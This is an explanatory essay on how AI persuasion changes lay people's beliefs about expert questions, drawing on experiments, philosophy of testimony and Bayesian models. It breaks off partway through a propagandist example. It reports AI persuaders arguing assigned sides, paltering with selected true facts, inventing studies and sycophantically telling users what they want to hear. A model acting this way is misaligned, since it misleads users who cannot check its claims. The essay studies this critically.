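# Persuasion by AI systems and public belief about expert questions

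## Expert questions, lay audiences and how belief change is measured

Persuasion by AI systems occurs when text written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes what people believe, favour or do. Much of it concerns questions that readers cannot check. For example, a gardener with no training in toxicology might think there is a 55% chance that her weedkiller causes cancer. She asks a chatbot, reads a few hundred words on animal studies and exposure limits, asks a follow-up question, and now puts the chance at 68%. She is more certain, but whether she is better informed depends on whether the weedkiller does cause cancer, which she cannot tell from the chat.

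Conversations like hers are common. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health policy research organisation, found that 32% of American adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year, mostly because they wanted quick advice. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported for the Pew Research Center that nearly all such users find the information helpful. But most of them can't check the answers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the answers are right. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study in which researchers asked five popular chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance in February 2025. Half of the answers were somewhat or highly problematic.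 The researchers had chosen areas already prone to misinformation, and those models are long out of date, so the rate is a poor guide to how chatbots perform now.

### Facts, attitudes and policy

An expert question is a question of fact whose answer takes specialist training or evidence to assess, such as whether a chemical causes cancer. Its lay audience is the people without the training to assess the evidence themselves. Who counts as a lay person depends on the question, so a toxicologist is a lay person when the topic is the safety of a bridge.

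Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not already know, which leaves them badly placed to spot errors. They also cannot count on later events to correct them. Feedback on dietary or financial advice can arrive long after the decision and reflect many causes besides the advice, and on some matters it never arrives. The gardener's case is among the hardest, because neither thirty years of good health nor an illness would show her whether the product is safe.

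A belief is something a person takes to be true. Beliefs come in degrees, so the gardener's can be written as 55%. An attitude is a stance for or against something, such as support for a ban on the weedkiller. Knowledge requires a belief that is true and held on good grounds. Philosophers have competing theories of what counts as good grounds, called theories of justification.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion broadly, as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes beliefs, attitudes or behaviours. By this definition, a chatbot that strengthens an opinion the user already held has persuaded her. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, also defines persuasion broadly but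 distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion openly uses reasons, evidence and sound argument, while manipulation covertly exploits weak points in how a person decides. Deception is manipulation that produces false beliefs. Jones and Bergen don't require an intention to deceive, because researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions. They also concede that there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation, for example when someone selects facts to support a case. Experiments therefore tend to measure persuasion in the broad sense. An AI persuader, meaning a language model instructed or trained to move a person toward an assigned position, is likely to mix rational persuasion and manipulation in one conversation.

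Policy questions have to be broken into parts before anyone can judge whether a change of mind was an improvement. "Should the council ban this weedkiller?" contains several expert questions, including whether the chemical causes cancer at the doses gardeners are exposed to, how many cases a ban would prevent, and whether whatever people sprayed instead would be safer. It also contains questions about values, such as how much inconvenience a small reduction in risk is worth and who should bear the cost. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still vote differently. If a chatbot moves someone from 40 to 55 on a scale of support for the ban, the shift could come from a better estimate of the cancer risk, a worse one, or a new view of what the council owes to the people who use its parks. Much of the research on AI persuasion uses policy statements of this sort, so its results measure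 how far people moved but not whether they moved toward the truth.

### How a language model comes to persuade

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers train it on a huge body of writing, often hundreds of billions of words or more, until it captures patterns in how people use language. They then train it further on people's reactions to its replies, so that it answers questions as an assistant would. Jones and Bergen give three reasons why a model's output may persuade. The model can reproduce the style of the persuasive writing in its training data, developers have rewarded it directly for persuading, and it has learned to follow instructions to persuade.

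A person can encounter persuasive text in three ways. First, she may ask a chatbot a question, as the gardener did. Nobody has assigned the chatbot a side, and any change in her belief is a by-product of the reply. The reply can still be false, because models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce fluent statements that have no basis in fact.

An operator, meaning the company, campaign or researcher who deploys the model, may also give it standing instructions to argue for something. Most experiments work this way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade British adults to adopt a set stance on a political issue, using one of eight prompts. One prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, another to tell stories, and another just to be as persuasive as possible.

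Finally, developers can train for persuasiveness itself, as Hackenburg and colleagues also did. Using 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions before and after, they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a given reply would move the reader. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Because this selection rule does not take accuracy into account, it will favour whichever replies move people more, whether accurate or inaccurate.

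The gardener sees the same chat window in every case, so unless someone tells her, she cannot know whether the paragraph about exposure limits is the model's ordinary answer or the best of a dozen drafts written to persuade her.

### The standard experiment

Most of the experimental evidence comes from one basic design, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement on British policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner, who tried to increase that agreement over two to ten text exchanges. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the same statement again. A control group gave the same two ratings but chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic in between.

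The persuasive effect is the average movement toward the persuader's side, minus any movement in the control group. The subtraction is needed because ratings also change when people read the statement more carefully the second time or cannot remember their first answer. If the persuaded group rises from 50 to 62 and the control group from 50 to 51, the persuasive effect is 11 points. Some researchers omit the control group. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, because earlier experiments of the same kind had found almost no change among people who chatted about something unrelated. They instead compared a group in which the AI argued for a claim with one in which it argued against it.

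An accuracy gain is a movement of belief toward the truth, whichever side the persuader argued for. To measure it, researchers need questions with known answers. They also need to choose the persuader's side at random, since otherwise the side might be correlated with the question's difficulty or the reader's prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues did both with a ten-question quiz that had two possible answers to each question. For each question, they randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and they paid quiz takers for correct answers. Another group took the quiz without a persuader. The difference in the share of correct answers between that group and the others shows the persuader's effect on accuracy.

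The same design gives the truth advantage, which is how much more successful a persuader is when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. This should be measured by how much people's answers change, rather than by how many people end up agreeing with the persuader. If 80% of people answer a question correctly unaided, a persuader arguing for the right answer starts with 80% agreement, while one arguing for the wrong answer starts with 20%. Jones and colleagues partly address this by having the AI argue against the participant's own first answer in the key trial. They then compare the rate of switching with a chance baseline, (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in that first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this baseline, someone with full confidence should never switch by chance, and someone with none should switch half the time.

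Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. The standard way to check it comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 forecasts by the stated chance of rain and looked at how often it rained in each group. After forecasts of 80% or more it rained only half the time, so the forecasters were overconfident when they gave high probabilities. Calibration in this sense applies only to a set of beliefs, so a single belief about one weedkiller cannot be well or badly calibrated.

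Good calibration is also not the same as knowing much. Give someone a hundred claims, half of them true, and let her answer 50% to each. Her calibration is perfect and she cannot tell a single true claim from a false one. Now let a persuader who pays no attention to the truth push half of each kind up to 63% and the other half down to 37%. In both piles half the claims are still true. She still cannot tell them apart, but now she is more confident than she has any right to be. (Research on trust also uses the word for a slightly different match, between how much people rely on an adviser and how reliable the adviser is.)

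### A persuader who tosses a coin

Suppose the weedkiller does not cause cancer. The gardener, at 55%, leans slightly toward a false claim. An AI persuader tosses a coin to decide which side to argue, and it is equally good at both. On heads, the AI raises her belief by 13 points, and on tails, it lowers her belief by 13 points.

We can treat her rating as a probability and score it by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 0 for a false claim and 1 for a true one. A lower score is better.

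| | Belief in the false claim | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| After, persuader argued for the claim | 0.68 | 0.4624 |
| After, persuader argued against it | 0.42 | 0.1764 |
| Average after | 0.55 | 0.3194 |

Across many gardeners, half move 13 points toward the truth and half move 13 points away from it, so the average change in belief and the average movement toward the truth are both zero. The average squared error still rises, from 0.3025 to 0.3194, because it increases by 0.1599 for those who were misled and falls by only 0.1261 for the others. It rises for any starting error e and shift d, because the average afterwards is ½(e + d)² + ½(e − d)² = e² + d². The increase is the square of the shift, here 0.13² = 0.0169, and would be the same if the claim were true.

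The coin-tosser looks harmful only because the score squares each error. With plain distance from the truth, the average error stays at 0.55. Squares are preferable for the same reason Brier introduced this kind of score, which is that a forecaster does best under it by stating the probability she really believes. With plain distance, a gardener who believed 55% would get the best expected score by declaring 100%, so the measure would reward exaggerated confidence. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every figure in the table.) The example is weaker where it treats a rating as a probability, because someone who drags a slider to 68 may only mean "fairly likely".

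The numbers in the example are close to those in real experiments. Costello and colleagues recruited participants who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and whose belief in it averaged 55 at the start. In one experiment, their belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI had to argue for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it had to argue against it. The coin toss stands in for any persuader whose side has no connection with the truth, such as an operator who argues whatever a client pays for.

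Two things could keep the gardener's beliefs from becoming less accurate on average. One is a truth advantage, meaning that the persuader moves her further when it argues for the truth. If it can push her 13 points toward the falsehood, it has to pull her a little over 17 points toward the truth to keep the average squared error from rising. The other is a persuader that takes the true side more often than the false one. With equal 13-point shifts, it needs to be on the right side about 56% of the time to break even, which seems easy for a chatbot that is just answering questions. The required share rises with the size of the shifts, reaching about 68% at 40 points a conversation.

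## When being persuaded gives a person a justified belief

A belief is justified when a person's grounds for holding it make it reasonable to think it true. The gardener's move from 55% to 68% might rest on such grounds or on good writing. Philosophers worried about this difference with orators and human experts long before chatbots existed.

### The orator and the doctor

In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), the orator Gorgias tells Socrates that rhetoric is the power to persuade judges, councillors and assemblies. Socrates replies that teachers persuade people too, as when a pupil learns about odd and even numbers. He distinguishes learning something from merely believing it, because a belief can be false but knowledge can't. Gorgias accepts that an orator in a law court produces belief without knowledge, since, as Socrates says, nobody could teach such a crowd about such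 important matters in a short time.

Gorgias is still proud of his skill as an orator. He has often persuaded patients to take medicine or undergo surgery after his brother, a doctor, had failed to. He also boasts that an orator would beat a doctor in a contest before an assembly for the post of physician. Socrates answers that this works only on people who know no medicine. The orator doesn't need medical knowledge, just a way of seeming to them to know more than the doctor.

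Gorgias's two boasts describe the same skill with opposite results. At the bedside he argues for what the doctor recommends, so if the doctor is right, the patient ends up with a true belief. In the assembly he defeats the doctor. A listener who knows no medicine can't use his fluency to tell the two cases apart, because he is fluent in both.

One of Socrates's reasons, lack of time, is weaker for chatbots. A chatbot could spend a month of evenings taking a gardener through toxicology, and if she could then check its next claim herself, as she might, it would have taught her. A fifteen-minute conversation about exposure limits rarely gets anyone that far.

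### Relying on people who know

If teaching were the only way to give people good grounds for a belief, hardly anyone would have good grounds for believing that smoking causes lung cancer. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists that belief among many he holds without having the evidence. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them.

Hardwig's solution is that if A has good reasons to believe a claim, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B's belief in the claim is rational. This holds even if B has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge its quality and perhaps cannot follow it. Hardwig argues that if we denied this, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, which seems absurd. But he also says that B's reasons concern A and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself, so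 a chain of people relying on each other has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

Many readers dislike Hardwig's conclusion that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient should not read up on her illness and then diagnose herself. She can raise objections, but the doctor is better placed to judge them. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the doctor is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such doubts about the doctor matter more for her than for another doctor, who could test the reasoning behind the diagnosis directly.

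Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. He says that either each of them knows the result at second hand or only the group knows it.

The gardener's chain runs through the chatbot to the toxicologists who ran the studies. It holds if the chatbot's answer depends on what they found, but not if the model invented a study or an operator chose the answer in advance. Hardwig offers her little help in finding out whether it holds, since he thinks lay people can spot only the more obvious quacks by themselves.

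### Five sources of evidence about experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks that lay people can do better than blind trust. He imagines two supposed experts who disagree and a novice who has no time to become an expert. The novice has five possible sources of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including degrees and other credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

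Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't assess. The expert's arguments therefore seldom give her direct justification, which requires her to have good grounds for accepting the premises and to see that they support the conclusion. But she may gain indirect justification from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

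This evidence is even weaker when it comes from a chatbot. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, explains that expert style is some evidence of expertise in humans, because people tend to pick up the facts of a subject while learning to talk like its specialists. Language models learn the style from specialists' text, so they can write in it whether or not a particular answer is right. A chatbot can also always produce a rebuttal, whichever side it is arguing.

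**Agreement.** Goldman analyses this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both accept it. The strength of their joint testimony is the product of two ratios:

[P(X accepts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X accepts H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

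If X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, X is four times as likely to accept a claim when it is true. Learning that X accepts a claim should therefore raise a listener's confidence in it from 50% to 80%. If Y is equally reliable and judges independently, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by four again, and the listener should rise to about 94%. But if Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the listener should stay at 80%. This holds whether Y agrees with X always or only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right.

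Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. That seems right for asking one model repeatedly. Different models may be partly independent, depending on how often they make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure but the gardener can't.

A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a degree is its scores on medical exams and other tests. These scores measure what a model can get right when asked directly, not what it will write when an operator has instructed it to defend a product. Magnus adds that companies keep adjusting their models, so an older score may be for a version that no longer exists.

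**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He notes that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to discover, but the interests behind a chatbot's answers may be among the hardest. The gardener would discount a leaflet from the manufacturer, but she would not see the manufacturer's standing instructions to a chatbot.

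Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has about which experts to trust. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but she can see on the day whether the astronomer was right, just as she can see whether a repair worked. After enough successes, she has good reason to trust the same person on something she can't check. Chatbots have one advantage here, because testers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers, far more than anyone could ask a family doctor.

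It is hard to know whether a source's track record carries over to a new question. Magnus says it would be a coincidence if an ordinary source stopped being reliable just where the reader's own knowledge ran out. But in 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 gave him good answers about a well-known philosophical argument and then terrible ones about an obscure thesis related to it. That model is long obsolete, so the example is little evidence of what current ones get right. An AI persuader raises a different problem. It could be accurate on everything the gardener can check and still argue an assigned side on the weedkiller, where she will never see whether it was right.

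### A more hopeful view

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) argues that anyone with a high school education and a web browser can usually find out which scientists to believe. In her account, such a person first judges how much expertise a source has, on a scale from lay people to leaders of the field. They then check whether the source is honest, which rules out cherry-picking data as well as lying, and whether it responds to critics. Finally, they look for a consensus among the sources that pass, using surveys of experts, literature reviews and statements by scientific academies.

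Anderson tried this method on climate change and found that it worked with little effort. A simple search led to Wikipedia, which reported that 97% of the climatologists who actively publish on climate change thought human activity was a significant cause, and that 32 national academies endorsed the theory. Yet the share of Americans who thought that most scientists believed in global warming had fallen from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. Anderson concludes that people can judge experts but often aren't disposed to. She cites an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which people judged whether authors with strong academic credentials were trustworthy experts. When the author called climate change a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as an expert, against 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called the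 risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

Levy also doubts that people have this capacity. In long-running disputes, both sides have impressive credentials, and the dissenters attribute the consensus to groupthink. A person would have to know the field well to judge whether its scientists defer to each other too much. Levy concludes that these criteria only help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. But that may be all the gardener needs. If she already trusts her country's public health agencies, she can use Anderson's method to get from them to an answer about the weedkiller, though the method won't help someone who thinks the agencies are corrupt.

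Chatbots make one of Anderson's tests less useful. She describes a critic of evolution who says there are no transitional fossils, hears a list of whale ancestors, and repeats the claim. Any reader can see that this is no answer. But Anderson grants that if the critic had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would at least have had the form of a rational response, so the critic would have passed. Language models are very good at producing replies with that form, so one that argues for a false claim will rarely fail the test by simply repeating itself.

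Chatbots could also make Anderson's method much easier to use. The gardener can ask one what the main health agencies have concluded and where they say so, and then read an agency's page. Her belief would then be based on the agency's statement, which the chatbot only helped her find. This depends on her opening the link, and Anderson complains that millions of people take in what the media tell them without looking further.

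### Whether a chatbot gives testimony

Testimony is the word of another person or source, accepted as a reason for belief. Accounts of it usually require the speaker to know the matter and be sincere. Magnus argues that a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it cannot know things or be sincere. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar position and uses "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they understand without having any justification. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that users already treat a chatbot's statements about facts as testimony and not as the readings of a tool, though they dismiss what it says about its own inner states.

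This dispute matters less for the gardener than it seems to. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, though the website has no beliefs either, because he has reason to think that the listing depends on what is in the warehouse. The gardener needs the same kind of reason to think that the chatbot's answers about toxicology depend on the toxicological facts.

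*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) examines the conditions under which people can rely on what models produce, leaving aside whether models have beliefs or intentions. It takes two conditions from the literature on human testimony. The source must be competent, and it must respond to the needs and vulnerabilities of the user. A source that is right on average can still fail to register the limits of its reliability in a particular case, so the user also needs a detectable sign of when to rely on it. An AI persuader may be competent, but its operator has given it a purpose other than meeting the user's needs, and the user gets no sign of that.

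### An argument against trusting persuasion

The doubts about AI persuaders can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A persuasive case justifies belief only if its persuasiveness tracks the truth, meaning that claims with persuasive cases behind them are more often true.
2. AI persuaders succeed about as well with false claims as with true ones.
3. A lay reader cannot tell a persuasive case for a false claim from a persuasive case for a true one.
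4. So the fact that an AI persuader has convinced her is weak grounds for her belief.

Bayes' rule shows what this depends on. Let q be how often the system argues for the true side, t its success rate when it does, and f its success rate when it argues for the false side. The evidence the gardener gets from having been convinced has a strength of

(q × t) ÷ ((1 − q) × f).

Under premise 2, t and f are about equal, as they were in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues. They therefore cancel, leaving the ratio q ÷ (1 − q). For a persuader that picks its side by tossing a coin, q is one half and the ratio is 1, so being convinced by it is no evidence that the claim is true, however good its case was.

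The best objection to applying this argument in everyday life is that most chatbots don't choose sides at random, and deployed systems may usually argue for what is true. If q is 0.9, the ratio is 9, and a gardener who started at 55% should end at about 92%. Her smaller rise to 68% is what Bayes' rule recommends if q is about 0.63. The conclusion therefore holds only if the system's choice of side has little to do with the truth. That is the case in experiments that assign sides at random and for operators who argue whatever a client pays for, but probably not for a chatbot that is simply answering a question.

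But the objection also implies that the quality of the argument doesn't matter, since t and f have cancelled. The gardener would have learned as much from a chatbot that had just written "no". Her belief is based on the word of a source that is usually right, so she needs some reason to think that q is high for this system, on this topic, under whatever instructions it has.

**Testimony may justify a belief without checking**, which would make premise 1 too demanding. Goldman discusses Tyler Burge's principle that we may accept what someone presents to us as true unless we have stronger reasons not to. Without something like it, children could hardly learn anything. But we can lose this entitlement. In Goldman's example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You are entitled to believe the descriptions until you open your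 eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Learning that an operator assigned the chatbot its side is like seeing the blindfold. Until the gardener learns that, Burge's principle allows her to accept what the chatbot tells her, and her belief may be reasonable even if the persuader did toss a coin.

**The reader may grasp the reasons**, contrary to premise 3. Anyone can check some steps in a technical argument. The gardener can notice a contradiction, redo a sum, or search for a cited study and find that it does not exist. Such checks make false claims harder to argue for, so f falls below t and her being convinced becomes evidence that the claim is true. How far f falls depends on the topic and on whether she does the checks. They also cover only what the chatbot wrote, and an argument can mislead by leaving things out.

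**The same problem arises with human experts.** Lawyers and lobbyists also argue for assigned sides, and lay people can't check their claims either, so if the argument applies to chatbots, it seems to apply to anyone paid to persuade. That is no reason to reject it, since jurors are not supposed to treat a barrister's eloquence as evidence. But jurors know which side the barrister is on and soon hear from the other side, while the gardener has neither advantage unless somebody provides it.

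### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in a similar way to Jones and Bergen. Simon says that persuasion offers reasons people can inspect and reject. This works well for a question like whether to repaint the kitchen. On an expert question, "inspect" could mean deciding whether a reason sounds convincing, or finding out whether it is true and whether it matters. The gardener can decide whether a sentence about tumour rates in mice convinces her, but she can't find out whether it is true or whether it matters. She is free to reject it, but her decision will have little to do with its merits.

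The text of a conversation may not show whether the persuasion was rational. Hackenburg and colleagues used a system that picked the draft most likely to persuade. Even if every draft consisted of facts and reasons and contained no lies, the system would still have picked one without regard to whether it gave a fair picture. To call that rational persuasion, one would want to know that the system would have written something different if the facts had been different.

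Whether someone was manipulated into a belief is also a separate question from whether the belief is true. An honest toxicologist who has misread the data can rationally persuade the gardener of something false. And if Gorgias frightened his brother's patients into believing, correctly, that they should take their medicine, he still manipulated them.

### Four readers

A single conversation can give a person a true answer without good grounds for believing it, or good grounds for believing an answer that is false or that they don't understand. Understanding an answer here means seeing why the evidence supports it.

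| Reader | Is her belief true? | Does she have good grounds? | Does she understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a truth by invented evidence | Yes | They look good, but nothing is behind them | No |
| Defers to a reliable system | Usually | Yes, if she has reason to think it reliable | No |
| Can repeat an argument but not check it | It may or may not be | Only as good as the source | No, though she may feel that she does |
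| Misled by true statements | No | They may look excellent | Only in part |

Suppose the weedkiller is harmless, and a chatbot convinces the gardener of this by citing a made-up twenty-year study that found no extra cancers among groundskeepers. Her belief is true, and it may be reasonable given the information she has, but she doesn't know that the product is safe, because Hardwig's chain doesn't lead to anyone who has the evidence. An experiment that measures only accuracy would still count her as a success.

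A second gardener uses a system that answers 95% of toxicology questions correctly. She reads only its answer, "no." If she has seen independent tests of the system, she meets Hardwig's standard and has a justified belief without understanding the reasons for the answer. If she picked a good chatbot by luck, philosophers disagree about whether her belief is justified. Externalists hold that a person can know something without having access to what justifies it, so the system's reliability might be enough. Internalists require her to have a reason she could give.

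A person might be able to tell her neighbour that the mice with tumours had received thousands of times a gardener's dose, yet be unable to say what would follow if the tumours had also appeared at low doses, or whether the same reasoning applies to her slug pellets. Her grounds are no better than those of a person who took the chatbot's word for it, though she may well be more confident and would do well on a test that asked her to explain her view.

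The last of the four readers checks the most, yet she is the only one certain to be wrong. Her chatbot cites four studies that found tumours and leaves out a dozen better ones that did not. She looks up all four and confirms that they exist and that the chatbot described them accurately. Anderson's honesty test covers selective reporting, but to apply it here she would have to know about the missing studies.

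## Models of how true statements can produce false beliefs

The gardener who looked up four real studies and still ended up wrong was a victim of paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying, which uses false statements, and from deception by omission, in which someone keeps quiet and lets a mistake stand. In the paper's example, a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate tells her that more than a hundred people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. She naturally concludes that the recruiter has other good options.

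Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, can work even when the person asks questions, whereas deceiving by omission only works on people who don't ask. AI persuaders may also palter. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a model appeared to do so when it was limited to accurate claims.

### Twenty studies of one chemical

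Suppose twenty independent studies test a chemical. Each reports harm with probability 0.7 if the chemical is harmful and 0.3 if it isn't. Fourteen report harm and six do not. A reader initially believes there is a 50% chance that the chemical is harmful, which is odds of 1 to 1.

By Bayes' rule, each report of harm multiplies her odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 7/3, and each report of no harm multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7, so one report of each kind leaves her odds unchanged.

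If she sees all twenty, six pairs cancel and eight reports of harm remain. Her odds that the chemical is harmful are then (7/3)⁸, or about 879 to 1, which is a probability of about 99.9%.

Suppose a persuader shows her only the six reports of no harm, and she takes them for a fair sample. Her odds of harm fall to (3/7)⁶, or about 0.0062 to 1. Study by study, her belief in harm drops from 50% to 30%, 16%, 7%, 3%, 1.4% and finally 0.6%.

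Her arithmetic is right and all six studies are real, but she wrongly assumes that if the chemical were harmful, each study she was shown had only a 30% chance of finding no harm. The persuader shows her only studies that found no harm, so every study she sees was certain to have that result, whether or not the chemical is harmful. Her only evidence is that the persuader could find six such studies.

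What should she conclude if she knows about the selection? That depends on how much she knows:

| What the reader sees and knows | Belief that the chemical is harmful |
|---|---|
| All twenty studies | 99.9% |
| Six reports of no harm, which she takes for a fair sample | 0.6% |
| The same six; she knows that there are twenty studies and that the persuader shows every report of no harm | 99.9% |
| The same six; she knows that there are twenty studies and that the persuader had room for only six | 37% |
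| The same six; she knows that the persuader shows every report of no harm, but thinks it equally likely that six or twenty studies exist | 62% |

In the third row, she can work out that the other fourteen studies reported harm. In the fourth, she learns only that at least six of the twenty reported no harm. The chance of that is about 0.58 if the chemical is harmful and almost 1 if it isn't, so her odds that it is harmful fall to 0.58 to 1. In the last row, she has to weigh two possibilities: six of six studies reported no harm, or six of twenty did. The first result is likelier if the chemical is harmless (0.118 against 0.001), and the second is likelier if it is harmful (0.192 against 0.002). Adding the probabilities of the two results gives odds of about 0.192 to 0.120 that the chemical is harmful, or a 62% chance.

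If she knows that the persuader is selective, she avoids ending up at 0.6%, but to get back to 99.9% she also needs to know how many studies there are. A persuader who wants to mislead her therefore has a reason to leave out the number of studies.

### A judge who knows what the prosecutor is doing

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, found that a persuader can gain something even from an audience that reasons perfectly and knows exactly what he is doing. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result.

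An investigation that always found the truth would lead to 30 convictions out of 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows these rates, so an incriminating report raises her belief in guilt to exactly 50%, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent.

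The judge's beliefs are still right on average. She ends at 50% in sixty cases and at 0% in forty, which averages 30%, the true share of guilty defendants. The same holds for anyone who reasons by Bayes' rule and knows how the evidence was produced, because if she could predict that an investigation would raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. But Bayes' rule fixes only the average, so the prosecutor can arrange for as many cases as possible to end at exactly 50%, the threshold for conviction. The judge's average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.15, but she still gets only 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

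A naive judge, who thinks the investigation always finds the truth, also convicts 60 people, but she is certain that each is guilty. Her average belief in guilt is 60%, twice the true share, and her average squared error rises to 0.30. The reader who treated six studies as a fair sample made the same kind of mistake. The persuader's selection could only lower her belief, whatever the truth about the chemical, and she did not allow for that.

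Some experiments randomly assign an AI to argue for or against a set of claims. If people fully accounted for this assignment, the AI could not raise their average belief in the claims when arguing for them and lower it when arguing against them. The conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues found both effects, so its participants did not fully account for the assignment, which they may not have known about.

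A chatbot can also mislead through its choice of facts when nobody has told it which side to argue. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each round, the user says which view she leans toward. The chatbot finds two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth, and tells her one. In some rounds it picks at random, and in others whichever fact better supports her view. It never says anything false. The user reasons by Bayes' rule but thinks the chatbot always picks at random.

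Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. This happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. They then simulated users who were warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out from its replies how often it was. Warned users did much better than unwarned ones, but still did worse than users of an impartial chatbot once a fifth of the replies were sycophantic. Selected facts misled warned users more than invented ones did, perhaps because sycophancy is harder to detect when every fact is real.

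Like the judge, the warned user understands the process and can still end up wrong. But Bayes' rule keeps such cases rare. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible, she can become 99% sure of the wrong answer in at most about 1% of conversations. Chandra and colleagues point out that if a billion people use chatbots, even a rate of 0.1% would mean a million people.

### Scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

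In 1954, a research committee set up by the US tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favourable to smoking. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a model to test whether such a strategy could work by itself, without the industry's political donations or the popularity of smoking.

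In the model, a network of scientists compares two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse. In each round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with their neighbours in the network. All the scientists then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no trials. On average, they start out giving B a 25% chance of being better, and they update on what some of the scientists tell them.

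The propagandist wants the policymakers to prefer A. He sees every scientist's results and passes on to every policymaker only the trials in which B did worse than A's known rate. He invents no results and has no influence on the scientists.

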